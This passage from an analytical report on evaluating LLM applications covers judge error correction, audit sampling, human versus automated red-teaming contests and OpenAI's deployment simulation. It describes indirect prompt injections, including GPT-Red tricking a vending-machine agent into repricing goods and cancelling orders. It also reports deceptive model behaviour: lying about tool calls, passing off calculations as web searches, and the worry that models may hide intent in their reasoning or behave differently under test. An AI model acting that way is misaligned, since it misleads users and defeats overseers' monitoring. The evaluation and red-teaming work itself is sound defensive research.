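Another approach is to rule out implausible error rates for the judge. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to 75 per cent intervals calculated from the human labels. This adds some bias but reduces variance. The mean squared error, which reflects both bias and variance, fell by up to about 9 per cent, or 30 per cent when they also split the outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

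These bounds don't solve the problem in the example, because they come from the same human labels. If 1,000 acceptable outputs contain 20 false alarms, the bounds allow false alarm rates from roughly 1.6 to 2.6 per cent, and a change of 0.1 points is enough to double the estimate. Chen and colleagues also didn't simulate any prevalence below 10 per cent, so their results on interval width don't carry over to rare failures.

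### Testing a failure rate against a limit

A builder often only needs to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) turns the Rogan–Gladen identity into a test for this. Feng, Shen and colleagues calculate the share of outputs the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly at the limit, subtract a margin for sampling and calibration error, and pass the application only if the observed share is below the result.

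Suppose the limit in the example is 0.5 per cent, and the calibration set has 1,000 acceptable outputs and 100 failures collected elsewhere. With a failure rate at the limit, the judge would flag 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.005, or 2.44 per cent of outputs. The margin is 0.73 points, so the application passes only if the judge flags less than 1.71 per cent. The judge flags 2.09 per cent, so the application doesn't pass, even though its true failure rate is a fifth of the limit. Even an application with no failures wouldn't pass, because the judge would still flag 2 per cent of its outputs.

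If people used those 1,100 labels on a random sample and found one failure, the upper 95 per cent limit on the failure rate would be 0.43 per cent, and the application would pass without using an automated judge.

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge-based test is more likely than a human-only one to pass a good application. They also prove that a test with estimated error rates is always weaker than one with known rates, and call the difference the "Oracle Gap". They call their protection against passing a bad application a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem includes an error term that vanishes only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may lose precision when failures are rare, and in their main simulation they set the limit on the failure rate at 25 per cent.

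### Reusing a calibration set for another model

Builders would like to calibrate a judge once and use the results for every later version. Whether this works depends on what has changed.

Rogan–Gladen still works when the calibration set differs from the evaluated outputs only in prevalence, but prediction-powered inference fails. Suppose the builder calibrates the example judge on a set in which half the outputs are failures. The judge flags 46 per cent of that set and people flag 50 per cent, so the original prediction-powered method adds 4 percentage points to the judge's figure of 2.088 per cent. It reports a prevalence of 6.1 per cent, about 60 times the true value of 0.1 per cent. Rogan–Gladen returns the true value because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

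The argument assumes that the judge is equally likely to flag an acceptable output whatever produced it, and a new feature can change that. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, for example, the judge raised far more false alarms once the assistant had memory. It rated 33.6 per cent of that version's replies unsafe. Correcting this figure with the error rates from the version without memory would have lowered it only to 32 per cent, still far above the human figure of 20.7 per cent.

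Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge and one calibration set shared by both models, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was that Gemma was 33 points less accurate, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 49 points less. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

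PPI++ with separate calibration for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but the interval started at 5.9 points and did not contain the true difference. PPI++ still needs separate labels for each model. Fiedler shows that it reduces to Rogan–Gladen when two models share a calibration set, since λ must then equal 1/J for the estimate to stay unbiased. In the rare-failure example, λ would be 1.14 instead of 0.043.

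Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to share calibration, but sharing can still mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were within half a point of each other. Checking J for both models also requires human labels for both, which cancels much of the labeling saved by sharing.

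A high J also doesn't ensure a useful corrected estimate when failures are rare. The example judge has a J of 0.88, far higher than any judge in Fiedler's study, but its corrected estimate is still useless at a prevalence of 0.1 per cent. A builder should also compare the expected number of false alarms with the expected number of failures, which here are 1,998 and 100.

### Reading everything the judge flags

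A two-stage design uses the judge's flags to select which outputs people read. People who read all 2,088 flagged outputs find the 90 failures among them, whereas they would find about two by reading 2,088 outputs at random. Reading the flagged outputs therefore finds 43 times as many failures for the same number of outputs read, even though 96 per cent of the flags are false alarms.

Having people read every flagged output also removes the problem with specificity, because they discard the false alarms as they read and nobody needs to estimate how many there were. A judge with a specificity of 0.97 would give them about 1,000 more outputs to read, but the count of failures would still be 90.

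*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly treats judge and human labels as a two-stage sample, in which the judge labels every item cheaply and humans label a subset at greater expense. The paper criticises the common practice of using human ratings only to validate a judge and then discarding them. In the two-stage design, the result comes from the human labels, and the judge's labels help to choose and weight them.

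The labels need weights if the builder later uses them as a calibration set. Suppose people read all 2,088 flagged outputs and 3,000 of the others, and find no failures among the 3,000. Pooling the 5,088 labels without weights gives the judge a sensitivity of 100 per cent (it caught 90 of 90 failures) and a specificity of 60 per cent (it passed 3,000 of 4,998 acceptable outputs). Both figures are wrong, because people read every flagged output but only about 3 per cent of the rest. Each label from the unflagged group has to count about 33 times.

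### Auditing what the judge passes

The judge passes 97,912 outputs, ten of which are failures. If the builder has a random sample of 3,000 of the passed outputs read, the chance of finding none of the ten failures is about three in four.

If an audit of 3,000 unflagged outputs finds no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate among all unflagged outputs below about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That still allows up to about 98 missed failures. With 90 confirmed catches, the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 90 out of 188, or 48 per cent. These results therefore can't rule out that the judge misses half of all failures, though a builder who sees them will probably feel that it misses very little.

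Larger audits improve this slowly. To show that sensitivity is at least 80 per cent, the builder would need to audit about 13,000 outputs and find no failures. If the unflagged outputs contained ten real failures, an audit of that size would miss all ten only about one time in four. If the audit of 3,000 finds just one failure, the estimated number of missed failures rises from zero to 33 and the upper limit to about 155.

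Human mistakes also matter more here than in the first stage. If graders wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 acceptable outputs as a failure, an audit of 3,000 will include three false failures, which become 98 after weighting. A second person should therefore check every failure the audit finds, which takes little time because there are so few. If graders catch only 70 per cent of the failures they read, an audit that finds none is consistent with up to about 140 missed failures instead of 98. Second checks of reported failures don't find the ones graders missed.

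The unflagged group can contain most of the failures. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranks 46,479 Pali-to-English translations by estimated risk and samples from both the high-risk and low-risk groups. The 500 riskiest translations contained 140 major errors, a rate of 28 per cent, far higher than in any other group. But the weighted estimate for the full set was about 1,363 major errors, so roughly nine out of ten were outside the top 500. A reviewer who read only those 500 would have found many errors but could not have estimated how many remained. A panel of language models supplied the labels, so the figures are better for illustrating the sampling design than for measuring translation quality.

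### What the two-stage design can certify

After reading the 2,088 flagged outputs and finding no failures in an audit of 3,000 others, the builder can say that the set contains at least 90 failures and, with 95 per cent confidence, no more than about 188. This assumes that the graders labelled everything correctly. The builder could certify a failure rate below 0.2 per cent but not one below 0.1 per cent.

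Reading 5,088 randomly chosen outputs would turn up about five failures and give nearly the same upper limit, about 207. The two-stage design is much better for finding failures, since it gives the builder 90 to study and fix instead of five. It is only slightly better for showing that few remain, because that depends almost entirely on how many unflagged outputs people read.

The design can't rule out a particular kind of failure. The judge may catch every rude reply and miss every refund paid without an identity check, so 90 confirmed rude replies are no evidence that it catches improper refunds. The judge may have missed as many as 98 failures, and all of them could be of one kind. If one kind matters much more than the others, the builder needs a separate audit aimed at it, such as one covering only conversations in which the assistant called the refund tool.

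The limit of 188 holds only for the population that the outputs were sampled from. When the application changes, people can keep reading the outputs the judge flags without recalibrating it, but the old audit no longer gives an upper limit on how many failures the judge misses. To put an upper limit on a new version's failure rate, the builder has to read a new sample of that version's unflagged outputs.

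## Contests between human and automated testers

Graders can only find failures that some input has already produced, so someone has to supply those inputs. Several contests have compared people with automated testers at finding them. Automated testers now seem stronger when the organisers fix the goal and allow many attempts, although people have done better than older attack programs and replays of known attacks. These contests don't show who is better at noticing a harm that nobody listed, because the organisers told both sides what to look for.

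### Crucible

Dreadnode runs Crucible, a free website of security puzzles. In many of them, a player tries to make a language model reveal a secret string. Code checks whether the player succeeded, so a judge's mistakes matter little. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. It reports a success rate of 69.5 per cent for automated approaches and 47.6 per cent for manual ones.

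These percentages are shares of entries, our term for everything one user did on one challenge. They are not shares of attempts, since only about 2 per cent of all attempts succeeded. The paper's challenge table adds up to 6,627 entries. Users automated at least part of 347 of them and solved about 241 of those.

Mulla and colleagues write in one place that 5.2 per cent of users automated their attacks, and in another that 5.2 per cent of attacks were automated. The figure is almost certainly the share of entries, because 347 is 5.2 per cent of the 6,627 entries.

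The automated share of attempts was far larger. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8 per manual session, but 868 automated sessions of that size would contain 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the data. If the figures are averages per entry, they fit the total almost exactly. In that case, users who automated made about 59 times as many attempts per challenge as manual users and accounted for roughly three quarters of all attempts. They made about 680 attempts for each challenge they solved, compared with about 17 for manual users.

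Automated testers therefore seem to have won by making more attempts, not better ones. That may not matter to a company testing its own product, which can easily make many attempts, but it would matter a great deal to an outside attacker whose account gets blocked after 50 suspicious messages.

Users also chose for themselves whether to automate, but the paper's table gives little support for the idea that the gap arose because they automated on easier challenges. If manual users had faced the same mix of challenges as the automated entries, their success rate would have been about 48 per cent, almost the same as their actual rate. Leaving out two challenges that nobody solved by hand narrows the gap from about 22 percentage points to 17.

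Differences between the users are harder to rule out. People who write a script to attack a puzzle are probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor, and 41 per cent of Crucible's users never solved anything. The labelling of sessions adds to the problem. Mulla and colleagues started from rules that labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who gave up after five tries usually counted as a manual failure, even if they would have written a script had they stayed.

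In 187 of the 347 "automated" entries, the user worked by hand in some sessions and used a script in others. The whole entry counted as automated even if a manual session solved the challenge. The success rate was 63.1 per cent for these mixed entries and 76.9 per cent for fully automated ones. A person wrote or adapted the script even for the fully automated entries, so the comparison in Crucible is between people who used programs and people who didn't.

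Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues call this 5.2 times faster, though the two medians give a ratio of nearly eight. They also point out that users don't automate puzzles they can solve by hand in a few minutes, so the automated solves come mostly from harder cases. The results for individual challenges are also inconsistent. For one challenge, the text gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes, but the table shows no manual solves. The timing data are weak evidence that people are faster at creative tasks.

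### GPT-Red against a human crowd

OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) reports a much larger gap. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page.

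*GPT-Red*, the full paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), describes how an attacker was trained against a defending model. Each round started with an ordinary task for the defender, one piece of content that the attacker could change, and a harmful goal. The attacker tested drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. The attacker earned a reward if the attack worked, and the defender earned one for resisting it and finishing the task. Both learned from the result, so each faced a stronger opponent in later rounds.

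When the researchers trained the attacker against a single defender, it often came to use only a narrow set of attacks, much as Perez and colleagues' question-writing model repeated one word. Training against many defenders reduced this problem. The whole run used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. That is far beyond the budget of a shop testing its refund assistant.

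The human results come from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for a prize pool of $40,000. Each of the 41 scenarios fixed the user's task, the place where the attacker could write, and the harmful action the attacker had to cause. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the action and its reply kept the user from noticing. OpenAI rebuilt this arena internally and ran GPT-Red there.

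It is unclear what the 13 per cent for people measures. OpenAI's post presents it as a share of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues call it an average attack success rate, and the two measures can differ greatly. In the competition, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5 per cent of attempts, yet people made it fail at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 per cent.

The competition data suggest that people broke GPT-5.1 in far more than 13 per cent of scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues later compiled a benchmark with at most nine successful attacks for each model and scenario. It contains 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, which must come from at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-5.1 joined only for the competition's last wave. If that wave had about half of the 37 main scenarios, people broke GPT-5.1 in at least 70 per cent of the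 scenarios where they could attack it.

The 13 per cent is therefore more likely to be the average success rate of individual human attacks. This fits the method Wallace and colleagues describe, in which they took scenarios with human-written attacks, removed each attack and had a model write a new one. GPT-Red may well still outperform the whole crowd together, but the gap is probably smaller than 84 to 13 per cent.

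Practice against the defender explains part of GPT-Red's advantage. GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without testing it first. It did much better once it could test drafts on GPT-5.1 and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. People in the competition could also retry before submitting, but a program can retry many more times.

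OpenAI's post gives no confidence intervals. With about 40 scenarios, the 95 per cent intervals would be roughly 70 to 92 per cent for GPT-Red and 6 to 27 per cent for people, so chance alone would not explain the gap. The larger concerns are that OpenAI built the attacker, the defender and the copy of the arena, and that it tested only one of its own older models, without the extra safeguards a product would have. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so outside researchers can't repeat the test, but they could run a different automated tester in the competition environment, which Dziemian and colleagues have published.

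After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red's success rate in the copied arena fell below 4 per cent. The old human attacks all failed too, although one was mistakenly graded as a success at first. This is good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists those attacks, but weaker evidence about what a new group of people would find, because people can adapt their attacks to the model they are testing.

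OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live application, an AI agent that ran a vending machine business in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to reprice an expensive item at $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. This test is more directly relevant to application builders than the arena, since it shows an automated tester finding real failures in a working product. But it covered only one product, and no human team attempted the same three goals for comparison.

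### Contests that people won

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates close to zero. Their study included an online competition with more than 500 participants. Participants succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none.

However, people had outperformed only replayed attacks, not automation in general. On two of the defences, the replayed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while people found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. An automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on both. Nasr and colleagues still considered people the most effective red teamers at the time, because existing automated attacks were slow, expensive and hard to tune. A builder who tests a new version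 only with old attacks that once succeeded is likely to overestimate its security.

People also outperformed automated attacks in an earlier contest on HarmBench, the standard set of harmful requests. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reproduces a review of that study. According to the review, people succeeded on 51.7, 75.4 and 87.9 per cent of requests against three defended models. An ensemble of automated attacks, counted as successful if any one of them worked, succeeded on 8.3, 10.0 and 68.3 per cent. The human testers had commercial red-teaming experience. The reviewer praises the study's analysis of attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

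The automated attacks in that contest probably date from about 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's best automated testers. But GPT-Red doesn't overturn the result. Its test involved planted instructions in a single document or tool result, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it has had less training on multi-turn conversations and on getting models to break content policies, the conditions under which people did so well on HarmBench.

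| Contest | People | Automated testers | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | 47.6% | 69.5% | Entries solved; users chose whether to automate |
| OpenAI: GPT-Red | 13% | 84% | Scenarios, according to the post; probably single attacks for people |
| Nasr and colleagues | All scenarios | None | Scenarios; the automated side only replayed known attacks |
| HarmBench study, as described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* | 52–88% | 8–68% | Harmful requests, across three defended models |

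Pooling human and automated attacks is often more useful to a builder than choosing the better method. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a test of a defence against planted instructions, seven expert red teamers worked for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model. The researchers combined the human attacks with those from two automated methods and replayed them against all six models in the banking test. Different attacks can break different cases, so the pool can expose more failures than the best single method. A human team that finds fewer failures than a program may still be worth hiring if it finds some that the program missed.

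The results of a contest also depend on how the organisers score it, since a tester that makes thousands of attempts can gain points from a weak judge's false alarms. In a tournament described in *RedTWIZ* (2025), an automated analysis tool accepted most of the successful attacks, while human annotators awarded one attacking team no points against one of the five defenders. Training can encourage testers to exploit scoring errors. In one task from Wallace and colleagues, the instructions banned special symbols, and the checking code counted an ordinary reply in Chinese as a breach. Their attackers often exploited such ambiguities.

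### What public events measure

The human score in a public event mostly reflects a few very active participants. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the top 50 participants accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity. Crucible's most active user made 37,698 attempts, or 18 per cent of the total, and the crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's models in 2022 showed a similar pattern. If two or three of the best participants had not taken part, the human result might have been quite different.

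Many successful attacks can also come from a few ideas. Dziemian and colleagues grouped the successful attacks by similarity and found one template that worked, with minor changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant contributed all the attacks in that group. The competition's 8,648 successful attacks therefore represent far fewer separate vulnerabilities.

Some of those successes were partly luck. The organisers normally ran each attack once, and when they repeated some of the successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

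Attacks on the most resistant models were the most informative. The benchmark includes 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and they succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Testers who practise only on an easy target may collect many successes that reveal nothing about a stronger one.

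The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the competition ended. This was partly because people reused templates that worked, but it also means that the closing date, rather than the models' resistance, determined how many failures the competition found.

### Harms missing from the threat model

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, objects to using such contests to argue that automation can replace human testers. Every benchmark, he notes, tests for a list of threats fixed in advance, called its threat model. The people who write this list draw on what they know, which today usually means the English language and American or British institutions. A program that searches the list more thoroughly will find more failures on it but cannot detect a missing entry. He calls the difference between the population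 a test covers and the population that uses the system the threat-model coverage gap.

He offers precedents from two other fields. For years, cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics, until a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud found that nearly all of it came from errors in implementation, deployment and human procedure. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. Researchers later reported that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. In both cases, the tests were sound for what they covered. These precedents show that a whole field can overlook a major risk, but not how often this happens with language models.

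The objection applies to GPT-Red's result and to most of the contests above. The arena gave GPT-Red a harmful action to bring about and a place to write, and Crucible's puzzles also came with goals. Wallace and colleagues concede this in a footnote, writing that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. But the human participants had fixed goals too, so these contests gave them little opportunity to show whether they are better at finding unlisted harms.

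Gaikwad also overstates how well automation has done. He writes that automated attackers win on HarmBench, among other benchmarks, but people won easily in the HarmBench contest described above. His argument doesn't depend on this claim, since a fixed list would limit what we can learn from a contest regardless of who won.

In a small test of whether the coverage gap still exists, Gaikwad machine-translated 100 HarmBench requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, then sent the English originals and the translations to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small trained judge, labelled the replies. After Gaikwad excluded 25 requests about copyright, the judge marked none of the 75 English replies as unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 replies in the other languages (9.3 per cent).

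Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Gaikwad reports a p-value of 0.0013, meaning that a split this uneven would occur about once in 770 tests if all the languages had the same rate. His calculation treats the 375 replies as independent, but they come from 75 requests, each made in five languages. Comparing each language with English separately avoids that problem and still gives p-values between about 0.003 and 0.03.

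Errors by the judge are a more serious possibility. Gaikwad acknowledges that no speaker of the five languages checked the labels. If the judge wrongly flags 9 per cent of harmless replies in these languages, it would produce about 35 flags even with no real failures. The earlier results on judges in Hindi and Telugu make this a reasonable worry. The flags also came mostly from one group of 25 requests that include background material, so a few flags change the percentages a lot. The highest figure for Yoruba, 24 per cent, comes from six flagged replies.

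Excluding the copyright requests also strengthened the result. The model would reproduce song lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so English looked worse on those requests. Gaikwad reasonably argues that they measured ability instead of safety, but he excluded them after seeing the results.

Even if every label is correct, the probe supports only part of his argument. It gives good reason to test a wider range of inputs, but it is weak evidence that only people can expand the list of harms. The harms came from an existing English list, and the model sometimes failed on them in other languages, but the probe didn't reveal a kind of harm that was missing from the list. A person had to decide to test other languages, but a machine translator and an automated judge were then enough to find the apparent failures without local experts, in about two hours on a consumer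 computer.

### Can automated testers propose new harms?

An obvious reply to Gaikwad is that a model can suggest goals as well as pursue them. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a method in which GPT-4T brainstorms examples of forbidden advice, such as how to steal a car. A second model then learns to obtain each kind of advice, and gets an extra reward when its attacks differ from earlier ones. So automated testers don't need a fixed list of individual goals, and newer models can probably brainstorm better than GPT-4T.

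But people had already chosen the category, forbidden advice, and the model filled it with new examples, such as stealing a car. Ahmad and colleagues credit human red teamers with discovering that GPT-4o could imitate a user's voice, which was a new category of failure. According to OpenAI's 2024 post, the company also had its own teams set the first priorities for testing and brought in outside experts to refine or expand them.

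Gaikwad says his claim about automation would be wrong if an automated tester that started from an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as evaluators from those cultures do. He also claims that the harms English benchmarks miss follow a pattern, which would be wrong if those harms turned out to be spread at random across languages and legal systems.

The third result concerns incident reports. When failures in live use reveal harms that a company's tests missed, the company can add them, which would make outside evaluators less necessary. Gaikwad answers that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so they are less likely to include harms to other groups. He would drop this answer if reporting systems turned out to detect harms in other languages just as quickly. A company that can search its own traffic for unfamiliar failures depends less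 on news reports, though it can still overlook failures its reviewers don't understand.

Gaikwad proposes scoring testers separately on how well they search a stated threat model and how quickly they find kinds of harm that nobody had catalogued. None of the contests above measured the second ability, but a builder could measure it on a small scale. The shop could give a human team and an automated tester the same budget and access to the refund assistant and the returns policy, but withhold its list of known risks. Reviewers who didn't know which side had sent each report would then count the distinct kinds of failure missing from the list. The human team should include people who know the shop's customers and speak their languages, because Gaikwad expects that knowledge to be people's advantage.

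## Measurements on deployed systems

Contests show which failures a determined tester can cause. A company about to change the model behind its assistant also needs to know which failures ordinary users will encounter, and how often. Two large projects have measured failures in live products. OpenAI took its inputs from real ChatGPT users and used models as judges. A group of public broadcasters put a short list of its own news questions to four live assistants and had journalists judge the answers.

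### How deployment simulation works

In deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues forecast a new model's failure rates before release and check the forecast afterwards. The method has five steps.

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
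3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the judges' instructions. Automated judges then label the replies, and the share they flag in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judges label real conversations with the new model under the same instructions, and the team compares the two sets of rates.

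The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories, 11 cover harmful content, such as hate or encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. Most of the other nine cover dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call or claiming to be working in the background.

The shop could test its refund assistant the same way. Before releasing the next version, the shop would run it on September's conversations, using fake tools so that nobody received a second refund.

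However, each replay produces only one reply, which can hide a failure. Suppose the old assistant checked the customer's identity in its second message, and the shop replays the conversation from the fourth. The new assistant can't skip a check that has already happened, so the shop can catch a skipped check only by replaying conversations from a point before it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but ordinary chats probably depend less on a fixed order of steps than refunds do.

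### How good the forecasts were

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the nine harmful-content categories that these tests cover, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54 per cent).

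The two methods differed in five cases, three of them involving extremism. The hard prompts drew no extremist replies from any of the models, so the test score was always zero and predicted no direction of change. Williams and colleagues counted each of these ties as a miss, which seems fair because a test stuck at zero can't show a rise. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. The live extremism rates are also uncertain, because 0.8 per 100,000 in a sample of about 200,000 conversations is fewer than two cases. When smaller changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

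Forecasting the actual rates is harder. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and live rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

Assuming that nothing changes does about as well as the simulation, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 both for the simulation and for reusing GPT-5.2's live rates, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 respectively. Almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the live rates, because fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare with every model.

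Williams and colleagues preregistered a test of whether simulation would be more accurate than the previous model's rates, and it was not (p = 0.66). The next table shows six of the 20 categories, three in which simulation was closer and three in which the previous model's rate was closer.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2 live | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 live | Closer guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
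| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Old rate |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Old rate |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Old rate |

The first row shows the method's best result. Lying about tools more than tripled between the two models. The simulation predicted this increase almost exactly, whereas a team relying on the old rate would not have expected it.

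The overall result depends heavily on a few categories. The preregistered score measures how surprising the live counts would be if the forecast were right, so large errors on common failures dominate it. Simulation would have scored better on average if the fabricated-facts category had been excluded.

Simulation also did better where rates changed a lot. It was more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, so the simulation's bias was enough to make it less accurate than the old rate there. Large changes matter most for release decisions, but nobody knows beforehand which categories will change. A forecast of "no change" is also bound to do badly on categories picked because they changed.

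The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the hard prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts beat the hard prompts (p = 0.006), but the p-value rose to 0.047 once the team corrected two errors it had found after seeing the results. Williams and colleagues say that the corrected figure should not count as confirmatory. Simulation probably predicts better than hard prompts, but the evidence comes from only one release.

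Live rates also change while the model stays the same. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between consecutive releases. OpenAI updates its system prompts during a release, which may explain some of this variation. The team now suspects it should have replayed only the most recent conversations instead of drawing on a long period.

### Calculator hacking

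The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which OpenAI also presents as the method's best discovery. In this failure, the model does arithmetic in the browser and presents it as a web search. The answer may well be right, but the user is misled about where it came from.

The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knows of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. The team's audit would have caught it before release. OpenAI adds that realistic conversations can bring out a new behaviour even if it never occurred in the original conversations. This is an advantage over searching old logs, which contain only the old model's failures.

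But the team already knew about calculator hacking when it made this check. The behaviour was also an easy target, since its rate in GPT-5.1 is the highest of any misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's chart of all its forecasts.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In a sample of 700,000 turns, that is roughly 246 cases instead of the predicted 12. The live rate was also about three times GPT-5.2's live rate of 11.0, whereas the forecast implied a drop of about 85%.

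To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations, which would reproduce the live rates if the simulated environment were faithful. The comparison suggests that most of the calculator hacking error came from the environment rather than from a change in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies through a different software pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem it says it has since fixed.

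An unfaithful simulated environment weakens the audit as well as the forecast. Suppose a new kind of failure occurred in live use as often as calculator hacking, in one turn in 2,800, and the simulation suppressed it by the same factor. The 200,000 simulated replies would then contain three or four cases instead of 70. That is well short of the ten sightings on which the team based its detection threshold, so the audit might miss the failure.

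### The same judge before and after release

GPT-5 graded replies both before and after release, so the "true" rates in these comparisons also come from an automated judge. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 replies actually fail, and the judge catches half of them and wrongly flags 20 acceptable ones. It will report 70 failures per 100,000 on live traffic. A perfect simulation graded by the same judge will also give 70, so the forecast will look perfect even though the actual rate is 100.

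The judge's errors may also change with the model, as they did in *Remembering More, Risking More* when the assistant was given a memory. If a new model's writing style causes more false alarms, the measured failure rate will rise even though the model fails no more often. The simulation will correctly predict this apparent rise, and the team will count the prediction as a success.

Williams and colleagues reused judges that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Reading a sample of the flags would further test the judges. At three minutes each, a person could read all 246 or so live flags for calculator hacking in about 12 hours and see how many were real. Estimating how many cases the judge missed would take far longer, for the reasons given earlier.

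For the honesty categories, the judges also depend on the model's written reasoning. A false statement counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was untrue. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. The measured rate would then fall even if the model lied as often as before, and a developer could easily mistake the drop for progress.

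### Tests that models recognise

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested than it would with real users. Replaying real conversations should make detection less likely, because the inputs contain no obvious signs of a test.

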